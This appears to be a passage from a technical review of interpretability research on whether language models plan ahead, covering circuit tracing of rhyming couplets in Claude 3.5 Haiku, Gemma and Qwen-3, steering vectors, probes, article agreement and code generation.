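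The codes discard much of the information in the states. For the shorter of the two puzzles, the autoencoder reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and its reconstruction error was about three-quarters of the size of the states. To check that the method still works, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied it to artificial pairs of states with known mutual information. The estimates were in the right order for every codebook size. The researchers therefore make only relative comparisons, dividing each value by the largest in the same experiment, and do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

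#### How far ahead the codes reach

Transformers the size of GPT-3 Small were trained on each task, some by ordinary next-token prediction and others by predicting several tokens at once, which should encourage looking ahead. One dataset consists of sequences from an artificial grammar, where most of the constraints are local. The mutual information between the prompt's code and the later states fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. A larger model with more than 300 million parameters showed the same decline, and predicting several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly.

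The path puzzles gave a different result. Each puzzle has a start, a goal and two correct paths between them, plus decoys and dead ends. When there were two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's code shared more information with the state for the second node than with that for the first. With four nodes, the shared information stayed comparatively high along the whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal when the task requires it.

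The models' accuracy complicates this reading. With two nodes in between, ordinary training gave 92% accuracy, well above chance. This is compatible with the failures Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, since the models trained on 16 million puzzles and the short paths leave fewer methods to search through. With four nodes, ordinary training gave only 60%. In this version, two of the three full-length paths from the start are correct, so choosing among them at random would succeed 67% of the time. The model must have learnt to avoid most of the short dead ends, but its accuracy is no evidence that it used the goal to choose the first step. Training on several tokens at once raised accuracy to 85%.

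Yet the prompt's code shared information with the later steps in both models. The prompt contains every node of every path, so its code can carry information about a later node even if the model has not worked out a route. Dividing by the largest value also hides the absolute amounts, so a curve that stays high may consist of small numbers. Codes made from the words of the prompt alone would be a useful baseline, as they are for probes.

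#### Alternative paths

For the other property, the researchers took puzzles that the model had solved and examined the correct path that it had not written. They divided the information that the prompt's code shares with this path by the information that the code shares with a decoy. The correct path and the decoy share only the start node, so a ratio above one is not due to overlap.

| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Trained to predict several tokens |
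|---|---|---|
| Two nodes between start and goal | 7.60 | 6.29 |
| Four nodes between start and goal | 1.45 | 1.82 |

The models represent the unused solution more strongly than the decoy in every case. The drop from the first row to the second may be partly due to the method, because the researchers gave each short path a single code but averaged over the separate nodes of each long path. The ratio also does not show that the model compares the two solutions. If it works backwards from the goal, it will reach nodes on both correct paths and none on the decoy, and may represent them all before it selects a path. This would still be a form of the option list that Pochinkov hoped to read, though for a puzzle with exact options.

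On natural text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues asked only where the earlier computation holds information about the coming tokens. They trained an eight-layer model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and made a code for every block of 16 positions in each layer. The most recent blocks and the last layers shared the most information with the state that determines the next token, and most of what the latest block shared came from its final position. Older blocks were also informative. They did not test for alternative continuations here because web text has no labelled second solution, though resampling can show where such text might branch.

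### Networks that play games

Chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, also have known good plans. Researchers found that a chess network's choice of move depends on its representations of specific later moves. A Sokoban network was found to perform better when given extra time to compute at the start of a level. Both results suggest that networks can learn to look ahead internally. But in these games a move is good only because of the moves that can follow it, so training rewards looking ahead at almost every turn. The rules also fix what each move does, so researchers can calculate the best continuation and look for it in the network. A language model learns mainly by predicting what people wrote, and can often predict the next word well from the few before it. Prose rarely has one best continuation, and a poor sentence seldom makes a good ending impossible, whereas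 a box pushed into a corner can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. The game results show what a network can learn when training strongly rewards planning, but they don't show how much training on ordinary text rewards it.

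## Feature circuits for planned words

Rhyme makes planning easier to study in ordinary text because it limits which words can end the second line of a couplet. Researchers therefore know roughly what a plan would contain and where its effects would appear. To look for a plan in a trained model, they break the model's computation down into features, most of which represent one recognisable concept, and trace which features led to a given word. If the model chooses "rabbit" before it starts a line, a feature for "rabbit" should already be active, and changing that feature should change the line.

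### Transcoders

The features usually come from transcoders, auxiliary networks that predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector. Because a transcoder predicts this output instead of reconstructing its own input, as a sparse autoencoder does, its features describe a step of the model's computation as well as the contents of a state.

Let $h$ be the vector that enters the MLP and $h'$ the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The transcoder computes

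$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In the second equation, the decoder, each active feature adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the output in proportion to its activation. Training brings $\hat h'$ as close as possible to $h'$ while keeping most features at zero, and the language model stays fixed. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer, far more than the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so there is less need for one feature to cover several concepts.

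To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at which tokens' scores its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ raises most. For example, a feature active in texts about accounting that raises the score of "accountant" gets the label "accountant". To test the label, they change $z$ to $z'$ and add $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's output. They can set the feature's activation to zero to ablate it, multiply the activation to boost the feature, or make the activation negative to push the model away from the concept.

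Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the MLP there and of every MLP above it. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all layers up to that one:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

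where $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. This makes the resulting circuits much simpler, but the transcoder costs more to train.

### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues trace a circuit for one prompt and one output token in four steps:

1. *Replace the MLPs.* The transcoders take over the work of the MLPs. The result is only a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest tokens.
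2. *Add error terms.* For the prompt in question, the researchers record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. The copy now gives exactly the original output, but only for this prompt.
3. *Freeze the attention patterns.* The attention weights, and the rescaling factors in layer normalisation, keep the values they had in the original run.
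4. *Compute direct effects.* With everything else fixed, a feature's influence on the input of a later feature is a simple product.

The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input by routes that pass through no other feature. If "accountant" has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the input of a feature that promotes "an", the direct effect is 0.6. The effects of all sources add up to the target's input.

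Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so researchers typically prune about nine-tenths of the features, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. The remaining circuit is a hypothesis about the original model, because the error terms guarantee the right output even where the transcoders compute it differently. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

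Because the attention patterns are frozen, a circuit shows what information an attention head copied from an earlier position, but not why the head attended to that position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in French. The "antonym" features seem to help produce "large" by changing where attention heads attend, but the circuit does not show this. Similarly, a model could write most of a line of verse without planning its ending, and attend back to the rhyme only when the line is nearly over. The circuit would show the rhyme information being copied forward, but not why the model attended to it at that point.

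### A couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted the model with the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". With greedy decoding, it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the subject only at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

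An important part of the circuit is at the line break, before the second line begins. Features at the word "it" activate features for its rhyming sound. These activate features at the line break for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promote features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit".

The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end its line with "habit". They also injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". They repeated this at each token in turn, and it changed the probability of the final word only when applied at the line break. If the injection had merely made the model more likely to write "green", it should also have worked closer to the end of the line.

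The "rabbit" features also affect the words in between. In the circuit for the word "like", they promote features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording before the end changed to suit "habit", which is evidence of backward planning.

They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected features overrode the rhyme, but both lines still lead naturally to their endings. One of the lines listed as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit"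 feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

Injecting a feature shows that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break, but not that it normally stores one there. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. They estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. The rhyme study is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a line towards its last word, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

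### The same test in small open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on the same model. They can run similar experiments on open models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for doing so.

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Using sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs instead of transcoders, they checked each prediction before "habit" for a feature that met their two criteria for planning, and found none.

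They then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. It contains about 26,000 features, counted separately for each position. One group responds to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" itself had a causal effect only at the last step. The researchers conclude that Gemma improvised, combining clues about sound and theme once it reached the end of the line. The line fits this account, since "crunchy" describes a carrot much better than a habit.

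*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to replicate the Haiku result with cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's word for a decision that a model makes early and no later layer corrects. The prompts are four-line verses that stop just before the last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words such as "out", injected a feature for "around" at one position at a time, and measured the probability that the model would write "around" next. The probability was about 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 46%.

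The first version of the paper presented this sharp peak as a replication. According to a correction from July 2026, which restricts the claim, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt but has no effect at the line break in these models. This undermines the comparison with Haiku. In Jacopin's prompts, the rhyming word is the next token, so changing the state at the last position alters the model's next prediction, which involves no foresight. The flat values at earlier positions are also unsurprising, because the "around" feature is in layer 22 of 26, which leaves attention only a few layers to carry it forward.

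The evidence is also thin. For Gemma, Jacopin combined four prompts with 34 alternative rhymes each. The injected word's probability was highest at the last position in 95 of these 136 combinations, but it reached 10% in only nine and stayed below one in a million in 98. The paper compares "steering success" of 52% for Gemma and 78% for Llama with 70% for Haiku, but the Gemma and Llama figures are the highest probabilities from single combinations, while Haiku's is a share of cases.

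Jacopin also measured how the intervention changed the attention patterns, which circuit tracing leaves out. One head in layer 21 of Gemma changed most, with its attention to the chosen position falling from 32% to 27%. When Jacopin injected the new rhyme without suppressing the old one, the change was 13 times smaller, so the original change came mostly from suppressing the old rhyme. These measurements come from a single Gemma prompt, and a shift in attention does not show that the head carries the rhyme.

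Six methods without transcoders failed to redirect Gemma's rhymes at all. Jacopin originally concluded that transcoders are necessary, but the corrected version limits the claim to those six methods, since Maar and colleagues had steered rhymes without transcoders. The six tests also used a stricter measure of success, counting only cases where the target became the model's most likely word.

Neither study contradicts the result for Haiku, because models with one or two billion parameters may be too small for this kind of planning. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes from one family.

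### Couplets in the Qwen-3 family

Hanna and Ameisen made that comparison, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. To avoid couplets that the models might have memorised, they had the 32-billion-parameter version write 985 new first lines on 43 topics. Each model then wrote a second line by greedy decoding, and the researchers checked the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

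For each model, they traced circuits for up to 100 successful couplets. In one, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its circuit for this couplet is quite different from Haiku's. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where the model has features for the sound of "stayed". The heads copy this information into the second line, where it eventually leads the model to write "laid".

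Part of this account concerns the reasons for attention, which the circuits leave out, so the researchers tested it separately:

- When they multiplied the features for the approaching end of a line by 5 early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon. Some wrote several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- When they multiplied the same features by −5, all the models but the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the time, on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. Their lines remained fluent.
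- When they redirected just five attention heads away from the end of the first line, rhyming accuracy also fell far below its original level, though by 20 to 30 percentage points less than in the previous test.

The models therefore depend on looking back at the first line, and they do it late, even though the features for the rhyming sound are already present at the end of that line. To test whether these features determine the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied them by −3, which pushes the model away from the original sound. They also took the rhyme features from a randomly chosen couplet, multiplied them by 7 and added them at the same position. The 8B and 14B models then ended their lines on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

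The researchers compare the 40% with the 60% of couplets that the 14B model rhymes without steering. This comparison makes the 40% look slightly better than it should, because they steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed. Still, changing the end of one line often determined the sound at the end of the next, which meets their condition for forward planning.

The words in between changed too. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered lines departed from the original wording earlier than lines sampled at a temperature of 1. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from the original and the steered line and had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the steered words did not make the rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the steering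 but kept the steered words, the models went back to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time.

The models thus carry a rhyme forward without adapting the line to it. One reason may be that they store a sound, whereas Haiku stores candidate words. A line that has to end in "rabbit" must lead up to an animal, but a line that has to end in the sound of "stayed" can begin almost any way, because so many words would fit. The result may therefore arise partly because a rhyme constrains a line so little. The result is also slightly weaker in larger models, since the 8B and 14B models did somewhat better with the steered words than with the original ones. In patching experiments by Ma and Rui on models from three families, only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break.

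### Planning a short phrase

A few of the 14B model's circuits contained features closer to the "rabbit" feature. Each was a feature for one particular word and was active shortly before the model wrote it, often in a phrase that needs some preparation. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call such features candidates for local planning, which is planning for a phrase rather than a whole line.

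They tested the features outside poetry, using openings of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. These openings gave the model no particular word to aim for. They boosted a feature to 3, 5 or 7 times its original strength and let the model continue. In one story, a girl named Mia saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

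A successful output had to contain the word, remain coherent and include new wording that prepared for the word. A program checked for the word. A Claude model judged coherence, agreeing with human ratings 80% of the time, and people judged the wording in 100 examples per model. Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even the 14B model met all three requirements in only about 10% of cases. Stronger boosting could make a model insert the word where it did not fit, or just repeat it.

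The researchers suggest that the features may work by promoting common word sequences that end in the target word. If so, the model only needs to have learnt that "in the" often comes before "night", and doesn't need a general ability to work backwards from a goal.

### The word before the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen found the clearest evidence of planning in the shortest possible plans, which look only one word ahead. They used three tasks in which a small grammatical word has to agree with a content word that comes after it. The first has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, including the sentence about financial records, where the model has to choose between "a" and "an". The second has 360 small subtraction problems. For example, if there were two cats and one went away, the model has to write "there is" rather than "there are". The third has 411 descriptions in Spanish, where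 the noun's gender determines whether the model should write *el* or *la*.

In each task, one form is more common than the other, and a model can do well on the common form without looking ahead. The researchers therefore report recall, which is how often the model produces a form when that form is required.

| Task | Recall of the common form | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|
| a / an | "a": above 0.8 at every size | "an": zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
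| is / are | "are": high at every size | "is": very low at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | *el*: high, but not perfect at any size | *la*: rises with size, but never above 0.6 |

The smaller models can evidently do the subtraction, but the result does not influence the verb in time. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models tended to change the number to fit the verb, writing "1" when the researchers supplied "is" even though the true answer was larger and "are" was correct. This suggests that a model can represent the answer early and still write a different one if the preceding text conflicts with it.

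#### From "accountant" to "an"

In the 14B model's circuit for the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that raise the probability of "an" as the next token. The "accountant" features are not specific to planning, since they are also active when a text simply mentions accountants. Even models that did badly on the first two tasks had some features for the planned word.

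To study many examples at once, the researchers identified planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. When a model had chosen the correct article, setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely but had almost no effect on "a". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by 5 made a correct "an" much more likely. Boosting the same number of random features did not help.

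This difference between "a" and "an" makes sense because a model that writes "a" by default is usually right without any information about the noun, but something has to override that default before it can write "an". Boosting also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have much of the mechanism even though they often fail to use it. These models had far fewer active planning features on the "an" examples they got wrong than on those they got right. The two smallest models had few in either case, and the 14B model had many in both.

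Most of the planning features' influence on the article passes through other features, such as those that promote "an". The "accountant" feature could also make "an" more likely directly, with no intermediate step that determines the right article, if the vector it adds to the residual stream resembled the one that raises the score of "an". To isolate this direct effect, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all the model's other features at their original values. Ablation then did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

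In the Spanish task, by contrast, the researchers found few planning features, and changing them made little difference. Some of these features respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so cannot help the model choose between *el* and *la*. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3, which is strongest in English and Chinese, is not good enough at Spanish.

#### One stored phrase?

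The interventions also bear on the objection that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single stored phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply using the verb in "there is 1 dog left". Interventions on that task had similar results. Ablation and boosting both affected "is", and the direct effect again accounted for less of the change. The number also depends on a subtraction, so the model has to work out the answer before a stored phrase could help it choose the verb.

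Hanna and Ameisen also found that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases. This also counts against the objection, because a phrase stored as one unit should be hard to continue after a different first word. The objection still fits the features for short phrases fairly well, since "in the night" and "recurring dream" are common expressions, and Hanna and Ameisen themselves think those features may work by promoting word sequences.

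A small experiment in Chinese extends the finding to a less predictable kind of agreement. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences, such as one where someone hears singing from a cage and finds a bird inside. They then replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. This produced the measure word for the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The direct effect was about half as strong, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

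### Planning in code

Writing code often requires more preparation than choosing between "a" and "an". A programmer sorting a list by its second column has to open the right kind of instruction several symbols before naming the column. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved correctly in MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems.

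The procedure starts from the features that account for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. It keeps those that promote a token appearing later in the program, groups them by that token, and suppresses each group to see whether the program changes. It then works backwards to find the earliest feature whose removal still makes the later token disappear.

Three of their examples count as planning under these criteria:

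- The model has to sort pairs of values by the second value, which Python numbers as 1. While it predicts a comma in the sorting instruction, features that promote "1" are already active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".
- The model has to compute the tetrahedral numbers, which have the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. When the researchers suppressed features for "2" before the opening bracket, the model abandoned the formula and tried to build each number from the previous one.
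- The model has to arrange digits into the largest possible number. It begins with "digits" because it is about to sort them. When the researchers suppressed the features for "sort", it started a different program that never sorts the digits.

The altered programs failed their tests in all three cases, so the features affect the result. It is less certain that they represent a plan in the first two examples, where the earliest feature is in the model's first layer. Information from the prompt has passed through only one round of attention by then. For the tetrahedral numbers, this feature is at the word "find" in the task description, so it is unlikely to represent the last factor of a formula the model will write much later. Suppressing it may disrupt how the model reads the task, and once the model has switched to another method, the "2" disappears whether or not the feature represented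 it. The "sort" feature is stronger evidence of planning, because it is in a later layer and directly before the word it influences.

The researchers classify other cases as "can't say". In a task about divisible numbers, suppressing the features for "for" broke the program, but that word also occurs in the prompt.

Across the problems, Gemma planned for some tokens and improvised others, sometimes one right after the other. Hanna and Ameisen likewise doubt that models have a single general planning mechanism. They think models learn separate abilities, starting with those that reduce the training loss most. A model constantly has to choose between "a" and "an", but rarely has to write a line of verse that leads up to a particular last word. They also suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its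 own mistakes.

Neither study found that later training creates the ability to plan. Nainani and colleagues report that the base version of Gemma, which has had no instruction tuning, can solve the problems that the tuned version solves by improvising. It does worse on problems that involve planning, but it still plans. Among the Qwen-3 models, the base versions from 1.7B parameters upwards were better at producing "an", while the tuned versions were much better at producing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since ordinary text contains many articles and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

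## Patching and steering single positions

Circuit tracing needs a transcoder for every layer, and few large open models have them. Researchers can look for a plan without transcoders by changing the whole hidden state at one position and seeing how the rest of the text changes. This works in any model whose internal states they can access, so they can compare many models on the same task. Two studies of rhyming couplets took this approach in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call planning a universal mechanism, present from one billion parameters upwards. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only one relies on information about the rhyme at the line break.

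### A steering vector for a rhyme

Maar and colleagues studied 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. The models have 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, which are groups of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines of couplets for each rhyme family. The researchers used 85 lines from each set to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

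To steer a model from rhyme family 1 to rhyme family 2, they compute

$$s_{1 \to 2} = m\left(\bar h^{\ell}_i(P_2) - \bar h^{\ell}_i(P_1)\right),$$

where $\bar h^{\ell}_i(P)$ is the average hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ over a set of training lines $P$. Suppose the average is (2, 1) for lines that end in "-ing" and (4, 0) for lines that end in "-ight". With $m = 1.5$, the value they used, the vector is (3, −1.5), and adding it to a state of (2, 2) gives (5, 0.5). Each line has its own subject, but over 85 lines the subjects largely average out, so what remains is mostly the difference between the two rhymes. Multiplying by 1.5 makes up for errors in the estimate.

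They add the vector at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. In one example, Gemma-2-9B continued "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers sampled 1,000 steered couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhyme families. Most models ended on the new rhyme about as often as they normally ended on the original one. The exceptions were Gemma-3-1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models that rhyme poorly even without steering. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the layer and position with the strongest effect for each model and pair.

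Steering at the last word worked in every model, but usually in the lower layers, which makes the result harder to interpret. In those layers, the state at "wing" presumably still represents mainly the word itself, so adding the vector may do little more than turn "wing" into a word that rhymes with "light". A model that does no planning, and uses the first line only when it generates the rhyme, would then produce the new rhyme too. The same objection applies to the rhyme features that Hanna and Ameisen changed at the end of the first line in Qwen-3.

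Steering at the line break is more informative because the model does not have to keep information about the rhyme there. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. A sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B fits this result. It is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after such a word, but only after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is still to come. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not at the line break.

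Both Gemma models seem to represent a sound there more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer between "light" and "night", two words in the same rhyme family. On the prompt they report, the steering vector changed the probability of either ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for candidate words such as "rabbit" at the line break.

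*Planning or Improvisation?* repeated the steering on three models, at a fixed layer about 80% of the way up. Steering cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, while slightly weaker steering raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. Neither change shows that the vector can select a new rhyme. The fixed layer was also a poor choice, since Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word works mainly in the lower layers. There is still good reason for caution when comparing models, because the length of the vector before multiplication ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B.

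### Regenerating the last word

A new rhyme at the end of a line does not show that the model prepared for it. Maar and colleagues therefore used their regeneration test, in which the model completes the second line without seeing its last word or the first line. One couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Given only the second line up to "every", most people would probably write "storm" next. A model passes if it writes "trick" or another rhyme for "brick" more often than chance. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the new words fell into the other rhyme families, and every model did better than chance.

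A shared subject could produce the same result. A first line about stars may well end in "night", and a second line about stars may end in "bright" even if the model never prepared a rhyme. The steered couplets help to rule this out, because their first lines end in one rhyme family and the steering pushes towards another. When the researchers regenerated the last words of these second lines, the new rhyme reappeared about as often as the original rhyme did for ordinary lines.

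However, a steering vector can also carry a topic. Many "-ight" words relate to light and darkness, so the model may follow "bathed in a golden" with "light" because of its meaning rather than because it prepared for a sound. Maar and colleagues reduced this problem for some rhyme families by replacing training lines when too many ended in the same word.

The test is also lenient because it doesn't measure how early the preparation began. A model that settles on "light" only after writing "Soaring above" can still pass with "bathed in a golden". Some lines contain hardly any preparation, such as "And stood for years, a testament to stick", which Gemma-2-9B once wrote after the line about the brick house.

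To see when steering begins to affect the wording, the researchers compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the vector at each position in the second line. In one example from Gemma-3-27B, the most likely token after the first word, "Now", changed from "it" to "all", although the two sets of probabilities were still similar overall. Larger models showed more of these changes, but they did not start much earlier than in smaller models. Among models that rhymed reliably, earlier changes did not necessarily lead to better rhymes, and sometimes the model used the rhyming word before the line's natural end.

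### Articles and verbs in answers

Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions whose answer is a noun. They paired nouns that take "an" with nouns of the same kind that take "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". They computed the averages for the vector from thirteen questions about each noun. They then took new questions about one noun and steered the model towards the other, usually at the last word of the question.

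Steering shifted the articles in the expected direction in all 23 models. For instance, when the researchers steered a question about an eye towards "heart", "an" became less common and "a" more common. Steering also changed the nouns, but on questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the new noun appeared far less often than it did when the model answered questions about that noun. Steering came closer to that level on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun in the pair could answer.

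These results are evidence of backward planning across one word. But the vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets of questions, which may include one that directly makes "a" or "an" more likely. Steering with an average difference cannot separate this direct effect from the effect of planning. Hanna and Ameisen checked for such a direct effect in Qwen-3 by holding the model's other features fixed.

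A small experiment with Gemma-3-27B partly addresses this. The model completed answers beginning "Now there" to questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" It normally continued "are 3". When the researchers steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they inserted "is" without steering, the model never followed it with "1". The steering vector must therefore have changed the number directly, not just through the verb.

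This example was unusually successful. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" and "1" only about 9% of the time each. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the answer from 1 to 3. A vector that acts on the verb alone would produce this second pattern, so the experiment supports planning in some cases but doesn't rule out that shortcut in others.

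### Two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B

If the state at the line break affects words later in the line, attention has to carry the information there. Maar and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do this in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and examined points in the second line where the steered and unsteered models preferred different words. Head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 stood out.

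To measure how much these two heads contribute, the researchers removed the steering and patched in only the outputs the two heads produce under steering. They then subtracted the model's score for the first token of the original ending from its score for the first token of the steered ending. A positive difference means the steered ending's token scored higher.

| First line ends in | Steered ending | Original ending | No steering | Two heads patched | Steering | Share recovered |
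|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | sun and rain | every trick | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | quite sick | in vain | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | bathed in golden light | where true joy will sing | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | the ages they sing | day and the night | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

For the first couplet, steering raises the difference from −2.6 to 5.48, an increase of 8.08. Patching the two heads raises it to 4.61, an increase of 7.21, or 89% of steering's effect. For the last couplet, patching the heads recovers 66% of the effect, but the difference stays negative, so the original ending is still more likely.

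Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They significantly affect the next token only at certain points, usually towards the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information the heads copy into specific words. Four couplets are too few to show how general this mechanism is, and the researchers do not know whether other models rely on so few heads. In question answering, a different head, in layer 39, seems particularly important.

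The table also gives an idea of how far ahead the model prepares for the rhyme. In the original lines, the wording starts to differ one to four words before the rhyme, much later than the line break where the researchers applied the steering.

### Probing and patching the line break

Ma and Rui asked more narrowly whether information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break. They used Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 models from 1 to 27 billion and Llama-3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model wrote its own version of the second lines. Ma and Rui then trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at various positions, and tested them on the other 200.

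In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between the two probes at any layer grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

A probe at the line break can predict the rhyming word before the model has chosen one. If attention has copied "fright" to the line break, the probe can learn that couplets with "fright" often end in "night".

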